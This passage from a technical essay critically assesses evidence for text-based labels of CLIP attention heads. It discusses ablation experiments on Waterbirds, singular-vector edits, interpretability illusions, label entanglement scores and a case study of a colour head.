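Sensitivity and selectivity can share one measure. Let $c$ be the head's contribution and $s$ the value of the property in an image, such as its dominant colour. The share of the head's variance that goes with the property is

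$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[c \mid s])}{\text{Var}(c)},$$

where the variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its entries. The numerator measures how far apart the head's average outputs for different colours are. A value clearly above 0 suggests sensitivity, and a value near 1 suggests selectivity.

Ordinary photographs can make this measure misleading because their properties are correlated. Beaches are often blue and yellow, so a head that responds only to scenes would have different average outputs for different colours. Recolouring each photograph in several ways avoids the problem. If 60% of the variance in the head's output then came from the recolouring and 40% from the choice of photograph, the head would be sensitive to colour but only partly selective for it.

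TextSpan's list is direct evidence only that the embeddings of the listed texts can approximate the head's outputs. A person reads the texts and chooses a label such as "Colors", and a different list might have explained the same variance.

### What retrieved images can confirm

The usual check on a label, which Gandelsman and colleagues also used, is to retrieve the images that score highest for the text. This partly reuses the score that produced the label, so the new evidence comes from whether those images match the text, not from a large gap between high and low scores.

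Even when the retrieved images match the label, they are a tiny sample. For three randomly chosen heads, the retrieval used the top three images per text out of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, or 0.006%. A head that responded to colour in a few hundred photographs and to something else in all the others could still pass this test. This kind of retrieval supports the claim that a head is sensitive to the labelled property in its top-ranked images, but it provides almost no evidence that the head is selective for that property.

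People who already know the text may also see what they expect in the images. If the text is "a ripe tomato" but the head writes redness, the top images might include some tomatoes among other red things. A blind test would show judges the images for one head alongside the text lists of five heads and ask which list matches. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Gandelsman and colleagues also compared images without text. For a given head, they measured the similarity of two images by the inner product of the head's contributions to them, then retrieved the images most similar to a chosen one. In one example, a colour head retrieved images with black-and-white objects, while a counting head, given the same starting image, retrieved images with two objects. This is better evidence of selectivity because the inner product depends on the head's whole contribution. If the colour head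 varied mostly with something else, the retrieved images should have shared that property instead. But these are selected examples, and a systematic test would measure how often the retrieved images share a colour, then compare that rate with the rates for other heads and for the full embedding.

In a larger experiment, Gentile and colleagues chose images without using the texts. For each singular vector, they retrieved the CC12M images whose class tokens in that layer were most similar to the vector. A vision-language model then rated how well the images matched the vector's concepts. Ratings were consistently high in the last four layers, especially the last. They also tested TextSpan, once with its original pool and once with ConceptNet, and concluded that its explanations were coarser and missed part of what the heads do.

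Because this was true with both pools, the small size of TextSpan's original pool cannot be the whole reason. But the comparison favours SITH, since describing one direction is easier than describing a head that can write in about 64 directions. The retrieval also used the class token, which contains the output of every earlier component as well as this head's. The images therefore show what a direction stands for inside the network, but not whether the head wrote along that direction for those images. Ranking the images by the head's own output could settle that.

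### Removing location heads on Waterbirds

Supporting a claim about how a model uses a head requires intervening on the model. Gandelsman and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbird and landbird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Models tend to rely on the background, so they often mistake a landbird on water for a waterbird. The standard score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

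"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" labels each head by hand from TextSpan's lists, then mean-ablates the direct contributions of all heads labelled "geolocation" or "image-location". As a baseline, it ablates ten random heads, repeats this five times and keeps the best result.

| Model | Original | Location heads ablated | Best of five random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
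| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Ablating the location heads produced a larger gain than ablating random sets of heads in all three models. The baseline is the best of five random results, which is harder to beat than their average. However, random ablation added 10 points in ViT-L-14, so only about 15 of the 25.2 points gained by ablating the location heads go beyond what a lucky random choice could achieve. The baseline matches the experiment in number of heads only if about ten labelled heads were removed, and the paper does not report how many were.

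Worst-group accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. In ViT-L-14, the worst group is landbirds on water, so any change that made the model predict "landbird" more often would raise accuracy for that group and lower it for waterbirds. The model's accuracies on all four groups rule out such a shift as the main explanation.

| Group | Original | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
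| Waterbirds on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbirds on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Both groups with misleading backgrounds improved and the other two hardly changed, as we should expect if the removed heads had been supplying information about the background. This is the best evidence so far that CLIP's decisions use what TextSpan's location labels describe. A comparison with the random sets would make the evidence stronger, but the published figures for those sets cover only the worst group.

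The same figures help us assess exclusivity. For each kind of bird, we can subtract the accuracy on the misleading background from the accuracy on the usual one. If the background influenced the decision only through the location heads, removing them should bring this gap close to zero.

| Model | Bird | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | Waterbirds | 22.6 | −1.1 |
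| ViT-B-16 | Landbirds | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | Waterbirds | 26.9 | 14.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | Landbirds | 47.1 | 22.0 |
| ViT-H-14 | Waterbirds | 32.6 | 19.0 |
| ViT-H-14 | Landbirds | 25.4 | 10.1 |

All six gaps shrank, but five stayed at 10 points or more. In ViT-L-14, about half of each gap remained, so other components probably also carry information about the background. These could be late heads with other labels, MLP blocks or earlier layers. The remaining gaps are only a rough measure of how much information these components carry, because accuracy does not change in proportion to the class scores, and some birds may be harder to see against water.

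The experiment also ablates the location heads as one group. Removing a single head might have produced most of the improvement, while removing others with the same label did nothing or even reduced it. Ablating each head alone, and then all the location heads except that one, would show which labels are right. The experiment does not test whether these heads do anything besides represent location. Accuracy on tasks where the background is irrelevant would help answer this, but Gandelsman and colleagues did not measure it for the ablated models.

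### Removing parts of heads

Gentile and colleagues repeated the test on ViT-L-14 with single directions. For each of the 4,096 singular vectors in the last four layers, GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how closely the vector's five concepts related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers then set the singular value to zero for every vector rated at least 3, so the head could no longer write along that direction.

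| Intervention | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values, average of five runs | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| TextSpan's location heads, zero-ablated | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| SITH's location vectors | 82.7% | 70.6% |

SITH used a different labeling method, a different pool and a language model instead of a human reader. Its labels still led to a similar improvement, so the original result is less likely to have depended on how Gandelsman and colleagues read their lists. The random control also removed the same number of singular values as the experiment did.

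Gentile and colleagues attribute SITH's advantage over TextSpan to removing only parts of heads. But they replaced the location heads' contributions with zeros, presumably because mean-ablation requires images. With mean-ablation, the original experiment reached 72.9%, higher than SITH's 70.6%. The type of ablation thus made a bigger difference (4.9 points) than removing directions instead of whole heads (2.6 points). Setting singular values to zero also changes the input to later layers, whereas the original experiment altered only direct effects.

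A gain in accuracy does not by itself confirm a label, because suppressing heads chosen without text labels can also improve CLIP. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of heads whose suppression brought matching images and captions closer together than mismatched ones. They suppressed a head by reducing its attention to image patches to a tenth and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The search typically selected 30–40% of all heads. Suppressing the selected heads raised ViT-L's accuracy on ImageNet from 72.62% to 74.11%.

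Someone who had labelled the suppressed heads "distracting backgrounds" could have presented the same gain as support for that label. The label has to predict which images will improve and which will not, and the Waterbirds groups let us check this. Testing on one kind of image is also not enough, because heads that seem harmful in one setting may be useful in another. When Lin and colleagues tested retrieving images from captions, suppressing heads raised average recall on natural images from 74.8% to 77.4%, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% on images of code, calculations and text to translate.

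### How removing a direction can mislead

Interventions on single directions carry a further risk. Suppose a head's output has two axes. The first tracks colour but doesn't affect the class scores. The second affects the scores, but the head's output along it is zero for every image. The head writes (1, 0) for warm images and (−1, 0) for cool ones, so it doesn't affect CLIP's classifications.

Removing the direction halfway between the axes, (1, 1)/√2, changes the output to (0.5, −0.5) for warm images and (−0.5, 0.5) for cool ones. The two kinds of image now differ along the second axis, so the class scores change with colour. The removal created this effect, but a researcher who saw the scores change might conclude that the removed direction had been carrying colour information to the decision.

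Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned of this in 2023, in work on language models. They studied activation patching, which replaces a vector's component along some direction with the component from another input. This intervention can work through a pathway that is normally dormant, an effect they called an "interpretability illusion". Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that, by this definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The two groups disagree mainly about when such an effect makes an explanation wrong. Both accept that a change in behaviour caused by intervening along a direction requires careful interpretation.

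Mean-ablating a whole head's direct contribution avoids the problem in this example because it replaces both outputs with their average, (0, 0), which leaves the second axis unchanged. The objection therefore does not apply to the original Waterbirds experiment.

SITH's edits could expose part of a head's output that was previously cancelled out. For example, a head might write (0.5, 0.5) along one singular vector and (0.5, −0.5) along another, so that the two cancel along the second axis. Removing only one would leave the other's second component in the output. Such leftovers seem unlikely to explain the Waterbirds result, since they would have to reduce the background's influence by accident while random removals did not. But the risk is greater for claims about a single vector. For direct effects, one can check by calculating how much the whole head contributed to the difference between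 the class scores before the edit. If it contributed nothing, the edit cannot have removed anything the decision depended on.

### How many heads share a label?

If several heads have the same label, the label doesn't show that any one of them alone handles the property. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, measured this overlap in labels in six models. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers and labelled five heads by hand. ChatGPT then labelled the rest, using those five as examples.

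The entanglement score is the mean frequency at which heads have the same label, so 0 means that no label repeats. The association score is the share of heads for which the researchers judged that at least three texts match the label.

| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 0.52 | 0.145 |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.354 |
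| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more interpretable, because their heads share fewer labels and have more consistent texts. The scores support this for the two large models they tested. Madasu and colleagues also write that OpenAI's larger models are more entangled than its smaller ones, but by their own scores the larger models are less entangled.

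The results are less encouraging in absolute terms. For the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, an association score of 0.562 means that 36 of the 64 heads in the last four layers pass. Each of the other 28 has a label that fits at most two of its texts. In the ViT-B-32 trained on DataComp, only 7 of the 48 heads in those layers pass.

Both scores also depend on how broad the labels are. If ChatGPT had used "warm colours" and "greys" instead of "colours", fewer heads would have shared a label, and fewer texts might have matched it. A single broad label such as "visual appearance" would have made both scores high. Someone comparing models should therefore fix the list of labels in advance. Ideally, the people judging the matches would also not know which model the texts came from.

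Entanglement is also a property of the labels, not of the computation. Two heads labelled as colour heads might handle different colours, in which case neither could replace the other. Two heads with different labels could also do the same work, if TextSpan happened to select different texts for them. Testing exclusivity would require ablating the heads separately and together. If ablating either head alone has no effect but ablating both does, each can replace the other. If the effect of ablating both equals the sum of the separate effects, each head makes its own contribution.

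### Starting from the property instead of the head

TextSpan looks for texts that describe a given head, whereas Basile and colleagues, in *Head Pursuit*, look for heads that specialise in a given property. They studied models that generate text, which use a vector for each word in the vocabulary to score it as the next word. They restrict the dictionary to words for one property, such as the names of countries, and run SOMP on every head, typically for 50 rounds. A head's score is the share of its variance that these words explain, and the heads with the highest scores count as specialised.

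This helps in testing labels because the researchers fix the property before they see any results, so they cannot adjust it to fit the texts the algorithm returns.

To test the selected heads, they reversed the sign of the heads' outputs while the model was running. As controls, they used ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, but none in common with it. In Mistral-7B, a language model, reversing 8 heads selected for countries (0.8% of the total) noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer was a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing the random sets had no significant effect.

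They also selected heads with a simpler method, the Logit Lens, which here scored each head by how strongly its average output favoured country names. Reversing those heads damaged answers about countries and other answers equally. Without the questions that weren't about countries, the Logit Lens might have seemed to work just as well. A test of how a head is used therefore needs examples whose answers should not change.

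The results for image captions were more striking. After Basile and colleagues reversed 16 colour heads in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images, colour words almost disappeared from its captions. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". The captions' measured similarity to human captions stayed above 80% of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by 5 raised the number of target words by more than 60% for colours, sentiments and quantities.

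When the researchers reversed heads they had selected using handwritten digits or house numbers, accuracy also fell on traffic signs. All three datasets contain numerals, so the heads may handle numbers wherever they appear. An intervention can therefore suggest a better label than the one the researchers started with.

The controls could still be stricter. Reversing a head that produces large vectors changes the model more than reversing one that produces small vectors, so the random heads should match the selected ones in output size as well as in layer. Reversing a head's sign is also a bigger change than removing the head, because its output is subtracted rather than left out. Basile and colleagues note that an incomplete or noisy list of words can lead to selecting the wrong heads.

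Ranking heads by explained variance can also mislead when a head's output varies along only a few directions, because almost any sufficiently large dictionary may then explain much of its variance. Suppose colour sentences explain 35% of the variance of head A and 40% of head B, while random sets of the same size explain 15% of A and 35% of B. The ranking puts B first. Subtracting the random result would put A first, because colour sentences explain 20 percentage points more than random ones in A and only 5 more in B.

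With this correction, one could run TextSpan on every late head using only the pool's colour sentences and ablate the highest-ranked heads. One could then compare the effect on images that CLIP can classify only by colour with the effect on images where colour is irrelevant.

### Heads without a clear role

Many heads have lists that suggest no label. The texts for head 5 of layer 22, for example, include "Harmonious color scheme", "An image of cheeks" and "Vibrant vitality". Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations for such heads, and each suggests a different experiment.

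The head may have no coherent role, but this is hard to establish because the only evidence is failed attempts to find one. The evidence would be stronger if different pools, images and methods all returned mixed lists. Ablating such a head might still reduce CLIP's accuracy.

TextSpan's pool may lack suitable descriptions for some heads, possibly including head 11 of layer 23. Two of TextSpan's first five texts for this head are about letters (N and J), and the other three are "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle". Gentile and colleagues worked from the weights, with ConceptNet's much larger vocabulary, and found that the head's five leading pairs of singular vectors all concern letters. Their concepts include strings such as "fnma" and "dbcs", and some of the matching images contain watermarks with those letters. The head therefore seems more specialised than TextSpan's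 list suggests. However, SITH's selection method favours concepts that resemble each other, which may also contribute to the difference. Running TextSpan on this head with ConceptNet would show how much the pool matters.

The third possibility is that heads work together. Suppose one head writes colour plus texture and another writes colour minus texture. TextSpan would return both colour and texture texts for each head, but texture cancels when their contributions are added, leaving only colour. CLIP's output depends on the sum, so labelling the heads separately would miss this cancellation.

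One could test this by running TextSpan on the summed contributions of pairs of heads. The 64 late heads form 2,016 pairs, so some sums would produce a coherent list by chance. A convincing pair would give the same theme on new images, and ablating both heads together would affect that theme more than expected from ablating each one separately.

### The example of head 11 in layer 22

The first five texts for this head are "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Minimalist white backdrop", "High-contrast black and white" and "Image with a red color". Four of the five describe images with little or no colour. "Colors" is a reasonable summary, but the head might respond much more to how saturated an image is than to which colours it contains. One could test this by shifting all the hues in a photograph while keeping their saturation, and then reducing the saturation while keeping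 the hues.

Basile and colleagues found that the head's principal components on ImageNet photographs differ greatly from those on greyscale sketches of the same classes. This is some indirect evidence that the head is sensitive to colour or saturation, but sketches also differ from photographs in texture and background, so the comparison does not isolate colour.

No published experiment has ablated this head alone and measured the effect on decisions that depend on colour. The Waterbirds results are about location heads, and the caption experiments used a different kind of model. Both make it more plausible that TextSpan's labels can identify heads that CLIP uses, but they are not evidence about this head.

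The lists alone cast doubt on exclusivity. Head 0 of layer 21 also has "A charcoal gray color" and "Image with a red color" among its first five texts. The lists for head 9 of layer 21 and head 10 of layer 22 consist entirely of colours and tones, such as blue, purple, yellow and orange. Gentile and colleagues identify another colour head, head 8 of layer 23, whose leading singular vectors all concern colours. The direction this head reads and the direction it writes often stand for different colours, such as orange and purple. A list of what a colour head writes therefore doesn't show how it responds to each colour in the image.

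The table gives a wording for each claim about head 11 of layer 22 and the state of the evidence for it.

| Claim | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | "Sixty texts, beginning with five about colour and tone, reproduce most of this head's output on ImageNet." | Very likely, but nearly any 60 texts would do this |
| Sensitivity | "This head's output varies with colour or saturation." | Likely from the texts and the sketches, but not tested with recoloured images |
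| Selectivity | "This head responds mainly to colour." | Not tested |
| Use | "CLIP uses this head when a decision depends on colour." | Not tested for this head |
| Exclusivity | "This is CLIP's colour head." | Doubtful, since at least four other heads have colour labels or lists |
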